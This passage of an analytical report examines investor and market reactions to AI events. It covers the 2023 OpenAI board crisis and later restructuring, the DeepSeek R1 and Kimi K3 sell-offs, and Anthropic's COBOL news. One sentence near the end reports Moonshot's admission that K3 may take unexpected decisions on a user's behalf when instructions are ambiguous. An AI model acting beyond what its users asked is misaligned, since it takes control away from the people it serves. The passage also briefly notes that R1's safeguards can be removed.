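Microsoft's shares closed at about $370 on Friday, $377.44 on Monday and about $378 on Wednesday. Beltran attributes Monday's rise of nearly 2%, to a record close, to the news that Altman was joining Microsoft. These prices are weak evidence of what traders thought would happen to OpenAI. The board announced the dismissal about half an hour before the New York market closed, so Friday's price reflects only the first reaction, and by Monday traders knew that Microsoft might get OpenAI's staff even if it lost the company. Microsoft reportedly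 owned 49% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $42 billion at the tender-offer price, ignoring the profit cap. That was about 1.5% of Microsoft's market value of roughly $2.8 trillion, so losing the entire stake could have lowered the share price by no more than it falls on an ordinary bad day.

### Investors, employees and a silent board

None of the investors had a formal right to reverse the decision, so their influence depended on what they could give or withhold. The strongest threat Microsoft could make was to withhold computing. Much of its investment consisted of cloud credits, and OpenAI could not have run its models for long without them. Microsoft does not seem to have made this threat openly, and Nadella's statement on Friday suggested that it would keep supporting OpenAI. But the directors must have known how much they depended on Microsoft.

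The lawsuit was probably a weaker threat. The investors had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns, so they would have had to persuade a court that the directors still owed them something. Even so, the prospect of expensive litigation might have worried three outside directors who had no financial stake in the company.

Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concludes that the threat of a mass departure ended the dispute, and that Nadella forced the board to give in by guaranteeing jobs to everyone who left. The timing fits this. Investors had been pressing the directors since Saturday, but that was evidently not enough by itself, because the directors still chose Shear over Altman on Sunday night. Engadget cites a Bloomberg report that they largely refused to engage with Altman until Monday, the day the letter appeared.

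The effects of Microsoft's offer and the employees' letter are harder to separate, because they came within hours of each other and each strengthened the other. Without the offer, employees who threatened to leave would have been risking their income, though some could have gone elsewhere; Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly offered to match their pay. If the employees had been content to stay, Microsoft would have gained little beyond two executives.

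Employees were in effect investors too, and the tender offer gave them a financial reason to side with the other investors. Thrive had not yet sent the money, and Shontell considered the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Founders had the most at stake. Sutskever, who left in 2024, testified in May 2026 that his remaining shares were worth about $7 billion.

Some signatories gave reasons other than money. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend. *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (Observer, 2026) reports that he called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary" because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Murati also signed, though she had provided much of the evidence against Altman. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times,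 2026) reports her saying that Altman was sometimes deceptive, but that she wanted him to stay and feared "the company completely blowing up". The number of signatures is also a poor measure of how many employees admired Altman, because once most of them had signed, staying at a company that was about to lose them was unattractive whatever an employee thought of him.

The directors made the reversal easier by refusing to explain why they had dismissed Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the board explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Sutskever recalled another exchange in which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied,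 in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible under the Charter, but it gave people whose jobs and savings depended on the company no reason to support the board.

Nadella was no better informed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* reports his testimony that the board's wording "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company Microsoft had invested in so heavily, and that he had wanted to hear about the incidents behind it.

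The board may have had reasons for its silence. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct but sent it only to the outside directors, in an email that disappeared after reading. He feared leaks and thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, so a full explanation might also have exposed her. Employees and investors had to decide whether to back a successful chief executive without being able to examine the accusation against him.

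The employees' threat to quit seems to have been the immediate cause of the reversal. But they would have had less reason to make it without Thrive's offer and less chance of carrying it out without Microsoft's. It is difficult to say how many would have signed the letter if the board had published its evidence.

### Whether it was a safety crisis

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with financial, business, safety or security practices. Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". Neither was well placed to know why the board had acted. Lightcap said in the same message that management was still trying to understand its reasons, and Shear had only just arrived. Mollman cites a Bloomberg report that Sutskever and Altman had disagreed over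 how fast to commercialise potentially dangerous AI and how to protect the public.

OpenAI's new board then hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary but not the full report. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the work, had joined the board as part of the deal that restored Altman, so they had some interest in a conclusion acceptable to all sides. But the summary also supports the old board in part. The lawyers found that the old board's public statement had been accurate and that it had the authority to dismiss Altman. OODA Loop (2024) quotes Taylor saying that the old board had "acted in good faith".

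More evidence came from *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk lost in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Altman's dismissal was a side issue in the case, but several of the people involved described it under oath. Fortune (2026) reports Toner's account of the board's reasons, CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* covers Sutskever's court appearance, and *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers Murati's recorded testimony.

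| Account | What was wrong | Connection with safety |
|---|---|---|
| Board's statement, November 2023 (OpenAI) | Altman was "not consistently candid" with the board | None given |
| Summary of the WilmerHale review, March 2024 (OpenAI) | Trust between Altman and the board had broken down | Neither product safety nor the pace of development caused the decision |
| Toner's testimony, 2026 (Fortune) | A "pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight | The board could not rely on what Altman told it |
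| Sutskever's testimony, 2025 and 2026 (Deposition Transcript; CNA) | A "consistent pattern of lying", and setting executives against each other | Such conduct would not help to create safe AI |
| Murati's testimony, 2026 (Harrison Dupré; Khaleej Times) | Altman told different people opposite things; she still wanted him to stay | He wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review |

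The accounts agree that the directors had stopped trusting Altman. They differ over safety, but much less than it seems, because some of the statements the directors distrusted were about safety procedures. According to Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Other complaints had little to do with safety. For example, the directors had discovered that Altman personally owned OpenAI's startup fund.

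A director could object to a false statement about a safety review without thinking the model was dangerous. She might conclude that she could no longer supervise the company, and that this would matter more as its models improved. WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the decision is compatible with this, if the lawyers meant concerns about particular products. One former director, quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, said the aim had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued more broadly that AI companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make profits.

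The evidence about the safety reviews has weaknesses. Sutskever's memo seems to describe the same incident as Murati's testimony, but she was his only source for it. He admitted under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. When Altman was asked at the trial about former directors' accusations of dishonesty, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Several witnesses also have interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies, and Sutskever still owns billions of dollars' worth of OpenAI shares.

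In these accounts, the board never identifies an AI system that had caused harm or was about to. I would call the episode a crisis of oversight, with safety among the things the board was supposed to oversee.

Investors learned that the board had removed a leader they valued, for reasons it would not give, and they expected to lose money as a result. The first step in the investor-fear hypothesis, learning of a danger, was therefore missing, and investors were not choosing to ignore one. The case shows that investors without a contractual vote can help undo such a decision within five days.

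The episode does not show how investors and employees would react to a board that published evidence of a dangerous model. Employees might then side with the board, and Microsoft might worry about selling the model to its own customers. But investors might dispute the evidence, or accept it and still prefer a chief executive who would carry on. Nadella's complaint that nobody told him about the incidents suggests that details could have mattered to him, but he made it in court more than two years later, when Musk was also suing Microsoft.

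### Faulty design or poor execution

Many governance scholars blame OpenAI's structure. In a December 2023 *Harvard Business Review* article discussed in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Roberto Tallarita uses the OpenAI dispute to argue that conventional corporate governance is ill-equipped for the problems AI poses. In this account, the board reversed itself to stop Altman from taking key staff to Microsoft.

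*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that profit pressure overwhelms boards with a social mission. Its title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who describe how a company with many small shareholders can lose its principles. A bidder who plans to raise profits by doing something harmful offers a good price for the shares. Each shareholder might prefer the company to behave well, but her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she sells. Managers who want to keep their jobs anticipate such a bid and adopt the harmful policy themselves.

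The chapter argues that the pressure on OpenAI's board came from "superstakeholders", people and companies that a lab cannot do without and that also share in its future profits. OpenAI had no public shareholders and faced no hostile bidder. Microsoft supplied the computing power, employees supplied the skill, and both had a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. OpenAI had taken power away from its shareholders, but it paid the people it most depended on with equity.

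This theory explains convincingly why the board was so weak, but is less convincing about what people were choosing between. If the dispute was about Altman's honesty, employees who signed the letter were not necessarily putting profit before safety; they may have believed that OpenAI's mission needed Altman. Later events fit the theory better. In *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, Meyer (2023) wrote on the day of the settlement that "the money won" and predicted that Nadella would meet less resistance to his wish for speed.

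In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter criticize the structure from the investors' side, objecting that labs raise billions of dollars from people who want a profit and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much of it to sacrifice. The title refers to the ice-cream maker whose independent board fought with its corporate owner over social causes. According to Governance Intelligence, they argue that the attempt to remove Altman endangered investors' money and damaged the safety mission, since most of the old directors left and several prominent safety researchers later followed. Lawfare raises the related problem that nonprofit boards usually choose their own successors and do not answer to shareholders.

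A reply to all these scholars is that the board simply handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They did not expect to destabilise the company. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. His memo had suggested several people the directors might talk to, but it did not occur to him to speak to them himself. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

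A better-prepared board could have interviewed those witnesses and published its reasons. It could also have waited a few weeks for the tender offer to close, which was due to happen in early December. Employees would then have had their cash and one less reason to revolt. But if the directors had consulted Microsoft or questioned more executives, Altman would probably have heard about it and had time to organise his supporters, as Sutskever feared.

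The board probably lost so quickly and completely because it carried out its decision poorly, but OpenAI's structure also left it little room for error. Even a careful board would have needed Microsoft's computers and the employees' cooperation, so it would have had to persuade Microsoft and the employees to accept a decision that might cost them money.

### What changed at OpenAI

When Altman formally returned on 29 November 2023, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board. Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer. In March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, he regained his board seat and three new directors joined. The board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These measures addressed some of the old board's complaints about oversight but left the nonprofit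 in control and the profit caps in place.

Investors soon pushed for larger changes that would give them more of OpenAI's future profits. According to The Fletcher School, they put $6.6 billion into the company in late 2024 on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company without profit caps. This is better evidence of investor pressure than anything from November 2023, because the investors wrote their demand into the terms of the deal.

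OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control of the company, which would become a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* confirms that the restructuring removed the profit caps.

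The Foundation formally kept the power that the old board had used. It appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But most of its own directors also sit on the company's board, so the same people are responsible for both the mission and the business. The main exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. Altman sits on both boards, and D'Angelo is the only remaining director of the four who dismissed him.

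Critics doubt that the mission still comes first. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, noted that the old company's operating agreement put the mission above any obligation to make a profit, and warned that directors of a public benefit corporation would have no duty to do the same. OpenAI replied in a statement on the new structure that the mission must always guide safety decisions. In an abstract on LexBlog, the legal scholar Andrew Muchin Goldblatt accepts that the new controls create real friction but argues that they respond to the wrong triggers.

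The Foundation's finances also changed. Under the old structure, it would have received most of its money only if OpenAI became profitable enough for investors to reach their caps. At the time of the restructuring, its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so a decision that lowered OpenAI's value by 10% would have cost it about $13 billion.

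## The DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025 and later capability shocks

Investors seem able to turn against AI shares within hours. On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value, more than any company on Wall Street had ever lost in a day. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost far less to use.

### A cheap model and a disputed training bill

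DeepSeek released the model, R1, on 20 January. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It is also open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, broadly supports this claim. DeepSeek compared the two models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI still expects o1 to be slightly better overall, because labs tend to publish results that favour their own models.

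R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens (the fragments of words a model reads and writes) and $2.19 per million output tokens. According to VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI*, o1 cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much.

R1's low price does not necessarily mean that it cost much less to run than OpenAI's model. Epoch AI attributes most of the price gap to profit margins, since DeepSeek sold R1 for little more than it cost to run while OpenAI added a large markup. If that is right, R1 was a greater threat to OpenAI's profits than to demand for chips.

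DeepSeek's low training cost also impressed investors. The company had reported spending $5.576 million to train V3, the model behind R1. Taboga compares this with estimates of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI recalculated the cost of training V3. Each trillion tokens of training data took 3.7 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 180,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took 2.66 million chip-hours and cost $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI added about $1 million for turning V3 into R1 and found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs.

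Others thought the $6 million figure misleading. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* cites Bank of America's objection that it leaves out research, experiments and data. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and faced $944 million in operating costs. Dario Amodei also disputed the American costs to which the figure was compared. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he says that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

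Both sides may be right, because they counted different things. The $6 million is roughly the cost of renting chips for the successful training runs, while the larger sum is what a company pays for all the machines it needs to attempt such runs. Analysts forecasting Nvidia's sales need the larger figure, because labs also buy chips for experiments and for serving customers. Anyone who reduced a forecast in proportion to the smaller figure reduced it too much.

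### A week's delay

In January 2025, investors were alarmed by a training cost that DeepSeek had published a month earlier, in its December 2024 paper on V3. R1 had been public for a week before the sell-off, and AI shares rose during that week. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) describes a sharp rally on Wednesday 22 January, after President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture backed by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle that he said would invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

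Over the following days, DeepSeek's free assistant overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and on Sunday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that surprised the United States in 1957. Taboga also mentions outside analyses of the model, which took time to circulate. Traders may have overlooked DeepSeek's claims until the app became popular, or they may have read them and waited for someone else to confirm them. Either way, a public document had little visible effect on prices for weeks, and the same could happen with a technical report on a dangerous model.

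### The fall on 27 January

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5% on the Monday, and the SOX index of chip makers fell 9.1%. The table groups some individual movements reported by Taboga, Carew and colleagues, and Morningstar's *AI stock rout*.

| Business | Share-price change |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia −17.0%, Broadcom −17.4%, Marvell −19.1% |
| Data-centre equipment and hosting | Vertiv −29.9%, Oracle −13.8% |
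| Electricity | Vistra −28.3%, Constellation Energy −20.8% |
| Investment in OpenAI | SoftBank −8.3% |
| Large technology companies that buy AI chips | Alphabet −4.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Amazon +0.2%, Meta +1.9% |
| Consumer devices | Apple +3.3% |

The overall fall in the market explains little of the fall in Nvidia's shares. If they usually moved twice as much as the market (a hypothetical β of 2), the market's decline would account for a fall of 3%, leaving an abnormal return of −14%. Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) puts the combined loss of chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI at more than $1 trillion. Even Texas Pacific Land, a nineteenth-century land trust whose shares had doubled on hopes of data centres in West Texas, was down over 11%, according to McKenna's *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (2025).

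Some of the money stayed in the stock market, and Morningstar reports that large companies with low valuations rose 1.69% on average. Some investors also bought government bonds, and the ten-year US Treasury yield fell to 4.53%, consistent with the lower yields that Andrews and Farboodi found around major model releases.

A 17% fall sounds like a forecast of disaster for Nvidia, but a small change of opinion could produce it. If a company's yearly payments to shareholders grow for ever at a rate g, its value is

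V = CF / (r − g)

Nvidia's shares had been trading at 56 times its yearly earnings. If Nvidia paid out all of its earnings, that price would imply a gap of 1/56, or 1.79%, between the return investors require (r) and the company's permanent growth rate (g). A share price 17% lower implies a gap of 2.15%. If r stayed the same, lowering the estimate of g by less than 0.4 percentage points would explain the fall. The formula is too simple for a company growing as fast as Nvidia, but it shows why such a company's share price is so sensitive to news about the distant future.

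### Chip sellers and chip buyers

Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Carew and colleagues that R1 could mean "less demand for chips", fewer power plants and fewer large data centres. Customers would save the money that suppliers lost in this way. For example, if a technology company planned to spend $60 billion a year on AI equipment and a new method let it do the same work with a third less, it would save $20 billion and its suppliers would lose that much revenue.

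Whether the buyer keeps the saving depends on what it sells. Meta uses AI mainly to improve its social networks and their advertising, so a cheaper model lowers its costs without obviously lowering the price of an advertisement. Microsoft and Alphabet use AI in their own products too, but they sell models and computing to other companies, and a cheap competitor could force them to charge less. Oracle had more to lose because it backed Stargate and rents out computing.

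This explanation fits most of the table, but Amazon also rents out computing on a huge scale, and its shares hardly moved. Dan Romanoff, an analyst at Morningstar, expected Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to gain from cheaper models in the long run and left his valuations of them unchanged.

### Danger in the market commentary

Same-day accounts by Carew and colleagues, McKenna, and Morningstar quote economists, fund managers and analysts on demand for chips, inflated share prices and competition from China. None of the accounts mentions AI danger. Three articles are a small sample, but the explanations they report fit the pattern of losses, because a fear of misuse would have given investors little reason to sell power companies in particular.

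R1's release did raise safety concerns. Once a company has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards. On 5 February, Schneider (2025) published an interview with Amodei in *ChinaTalk* that covered, among other topics, how readily R1 produced information about biological weapons. The interview appeared 16 days after R1's release and nine days after the sell-off, so we cannot conclude that investors had weighed the finding and dismissed it. The sell-off, which brought the largest one-day loss in Wall Street's history, did not depend on news that R1 was dangerous.

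### More efficient models and more chips

Some market professionals thought from the start that the sell-off was a mistake. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities called it a buying opportunity. So did Daniel Morgan of Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares and stood to gain if the price recovered. Brian Colello, who covers Nvidia for Morningstar, doubted that cloud companies would pause their plans, because they still could not get as many chips as they wanted. He kept his fair value estimate at $130 a share. Nvidia fell from $142.62 at Friday's close, about 10% above his estimate, to $118.42 at Monday's close, about 9% below it.

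The cloud companies kept investing after R1. The five largest American technology firms put $380 billion into capital investment in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, as Taboga reports. Share prices also recovered. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), summarising reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, links the recovery to new investments of many billions that OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced.

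Taboga explains the growth in chip sales by the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find so many more uses for cheap power. Efficiency raises total spending only if use grows by more than the price falls. Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If it is constant, then

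spending after / spending before = (price after / price before)^(1 − ε)

If the price of a unit of AI work falls by 90%, the effect on total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. With ε = 0.5, people use about 3.2 times as much, and spending falls by 68%. With ε = 1.5, they use about 32 times as much, and spending more than triples. Investors who sold Nvidia on 27 January were in effect betting that spending would fall.

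AI use grew after R1 came out. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from about 0.53 trillion tokens at R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI saw their share of this traffic fall from 64% to 23%, but the number of tokens they handled still grew nearly fortyfold.

Investors who expected chip orders to shrink were wrong, but these figures do not prove that cheap models caused the growth in chip sales. Models also became far more capable in those 18 months, and agents that work through long tasks use many more tokens than chatbots. Labs might have bought as many chips without R1, or even more. OpenRouter is also only one marketplace, and part of its growth may reflect its own popularity. SemiAnalysis offered some evidence of a link closer to the event. In a passage reproduced in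 OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, it called the Jevons argument overhyped but nearer the truth than the fear of idle chips, because DeepSeek's models had already created new demand that affected prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

### Calls to race and to restrict chips

Politicians treated R1 as a challenge from China. Trump called it a "wakeup call" on the day of the sell-off and thought it could be positive. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, as NBC DFW reports.

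On 29 January, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the United States should tighten its limits on selling advanced chips to China. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, both of which American companies would have. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he was unsure whether China could get the chips. If it could not, he expected the United States and its allies to be the only ones with such models, at least for a time. He therefore argued that R1 made the controls "even more existentially important".

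Amodei, who led a competitor of DeepSeek, denied that export controls were a way to avoid competition. Although he worries publicly about AI risk, in his essay he favored slowing development only in China and wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models" if they want to prevail. A forum post that quotes the essay objects that China and several other countries could steal the first such models. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from R1, that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to do more with less computing power.

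Some governments did treat DeepSeek as a risk. Taboga notes that Australia banned its products from federal government systems in February 2025 and that the Czech government adopted a similar restriction in July. The concerns behind such measures include privacy, cybersecurity and dependence on a foreign supplier. The two bans restricted who could use DeepSeek's products but did not stop the company from developing new ones.

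### IT-services shares in early 2026

A year after R1 threatened companies that supply the AI industry, Anthropic's products threatened companies whose work AI might do. Many banks and insurers still run their core systems on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and firms such as IBM earn money by maintaining or replacing those programs. In February 2026, IBM's shares had their steepest daily fall since 2000 after Anthropic said its AI could modernise COBOL programs.

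*AI Agents in Financial Markets* examines how this and two related pieces of news affected 31 companies. Eight sell services for old computer systems, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. The other seven are large software and infrastructure companies, such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe, and their average return is the benchmark. The figures below are average cumulative abnormal returns from the trading day before each event to the day after.

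| News from or about Anthropic, 2026 | Vendors | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: webinar on using its coding tool in IT services | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: coverage of its claims about COBOL | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March: its report on AI and the labour market | 0.0% | −3.1% |

The vendors' 6.4% loss in February is the clearest result, but its date is slightly off. They lost only 0.9% from 24 to 25 February, so about 5.5 percentage points of the fall happened on 23 February, when the business channel CNBC covered the story. Investors reacted to the February story in roughly a day, compared with a week for R1.

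The choice of benchmark matters more. News that AI can write and repair programs might also hurt benchmark companies such as Salesforce and Adobe, so the study cannot measure how far software shares fell in those months and may understate the vendors' losses. The study presents its results as exploratory. Across all 31 companies, being a vendor was associated with a return 2.6 points lower, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. How often a company's official filings mentioned old technology predicted almost nothing about its return.

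The financial companies stood to save money on replacing their old systems, much as Meta stood to save on chips, and the study predicted that they would fare better than the vendors. They did in February, although they still underperformed the benchmark, but in March they fell while the vendors did not. The study's plausible but untested explanation is that by then investors were thinking about the difficulty of reorganising a bank around AI.

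The vendors' investors had no influence over Anthropic, which was still a private company. By selling, they showed they expected Anthropic's tools to take business from IBM and its competitors. That expectation should make it easier for Anthropic to raise money.

### Kimi K3 and the rival Chinese labs

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Journalists quickly compared it with R1, but it was much more expensive. It cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and it used many tokens per answer. Running the full index on K3 cost $2,437, which was 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.8 times as much as on xAI's Grok 4.5, which scored somewhat lower.

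Taboga compares the market's reactions to R1 and K3. The January figures run from Friday's close to Monday's close, and the July figures cover the two trading days after the close on 15 July.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
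| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI futures | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | no data | −1.8% |

The broad indices fell almost equally, but different companies suffered. Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese labs listed in Hong Kong. Until K3 appeared, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the same index. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) reports that Zhipu fell 28.5% on 17 July alone, to a market value of HK$515 billion, which implies a loss of about HK$205 billion.

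In Taboga's interpretation, investors concluded from R1 that AI might need fewer chips, and from K3 that another company could now sell a first-rate model at the going price. Zhipu and MiniMax had little to offer besides their models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but they can sell them through their large businesses, and their shares held up. The same reasoning may explain why Meta's shares rose in January 2025 and fell in July 2026, since a strong rival model sold at an ordinary price competes with Meta's own models without saving the company much money.

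Taboga warns that these are "unadjusted event-window returns", not estimates of what either release caused. A rough market adjustment sharpens the contrast. With the same hypothetical β of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was −14% in January 2025 and −1.6% in July 2026. No plausible market adjustment would explain Zhipu's loss.

Much of the press nevertheless explained the Kimi K3 sell-off in the same way as the DeepSeek one. Vedomosti's *Китайская модель Kimi K3 обрушила акции мировых ИИ-компаний* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says investors feared that Chinese progress would reduce the need for American spending on chips and data centres. It also lists doubts about whether that spending would pay off, high share prices and weariness with AI as a theme. It does not list concerns about AI safety, although Hugging Face disclosed the break-in at its systems on the day K3 came out.

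K3 cannot explain all of the fall in chip shares. InternetUA reports that the chip index lost about 10% that week. If this is the index in Taboga's table, more than four percentage points of the loss came before K3's release. Kiến Thức's *Model AI Kimi K3 khiến ngành chip toàn cầu chao đảo* says blaming K3 is too simple and notes that TSMC raised its 2026 investment plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion at about the same time. TSMC's shares fell 7% that Friday even though it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, according to International Business Times' *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets*.

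The damage to the American labs is harder to measure. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes an estimate by Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, that K3 cut the combined valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic by $314 billion. That estimate does not fit the futures prices in Taboga's table. If both companies had lost 5%, they would have to have been worth more than $6 trillion together to lose $314 billion. Sycamore may have used other prices or a longer period, but his figure deserves some scepticism.

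By the following Monday, some traders expected more competition among AI developers to increase spending on chips, the opposite of the conclusion that drove down Nvidia's shares in 2025. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose as much as 5.4% as a result.

### Effects on the pace of development

American labs responded to both Chinese models by releasing more of their own. OpenAI released an open-weight family, GPT-OSS, in August 2025. Within days of K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators suspect that American labs keep finished models in reserve for such occasions. Taboga found no public evidence for this, and the labs may have planned the releases anyway. But no lab seems to have postponed a model because share prices had fallen.

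Moonshot paused new subscriptions because demand for K3 exceeded its computing capacity. The company had admitted that K3 can be too proactive when instructions are ambiguous and may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, but it still sought a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

In each shock, shares fell in companies that sold what the new product seemed to make less valuable: chips and electricity in January 2025, the maintenance of old software in February 2026, and second-best Chinese models in July 2026. Most of these companies have little control over how fast frontier labs work. Nvidia could in principle slow the labs by selling fewer chips, but a fall in its share price caused by fear of weak demand gives it a reason to sell more.

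Zhipu is the exception, because it develops models itself and lost a third of its value. After such a fall, it would have to issue about 54% more shares to raise the same sum. This restrains a developer much more than the small falls that followed most other AI news. But investors sold Zhipu's shares because a competitor had overtaken it, and the obvious way to win them back is to release a better model soon.

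## Studies of bond yields and share prices around many model releases

Several economists have averaged price movements around the dates of many model releases to see how investors usually respond. A single episode, such as the DeepSeek sell-off in chip shares, does not show this, because other news also moved prices that week and people tend to remember the releases that were followed by a crash.

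Suppose, for illustration, that daily changes in a government bond's yield have a standard deviation of 6 basis points (0.06 percentage points). Over 30 trading days, the yield will typically drift by about 33 basis points for reasons unrelated to AI, which would hide a fall of 10 caused by one release. Averaging over 30 separate releases reduces the unrelated drift to about 6 basis points, and a typical fall of 10 begins to show.

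The average change in yields could also be zero even if investors reacted to every release, as would happen if half of all releases raised yields by 10 basis points and the other half lowered them by 10. Averaging gives a minor update the same weight as GPT-4, and it doesn't remove the effect of other news that regularly arrives at the same time as new models.

### Falling yields and rising bond prices

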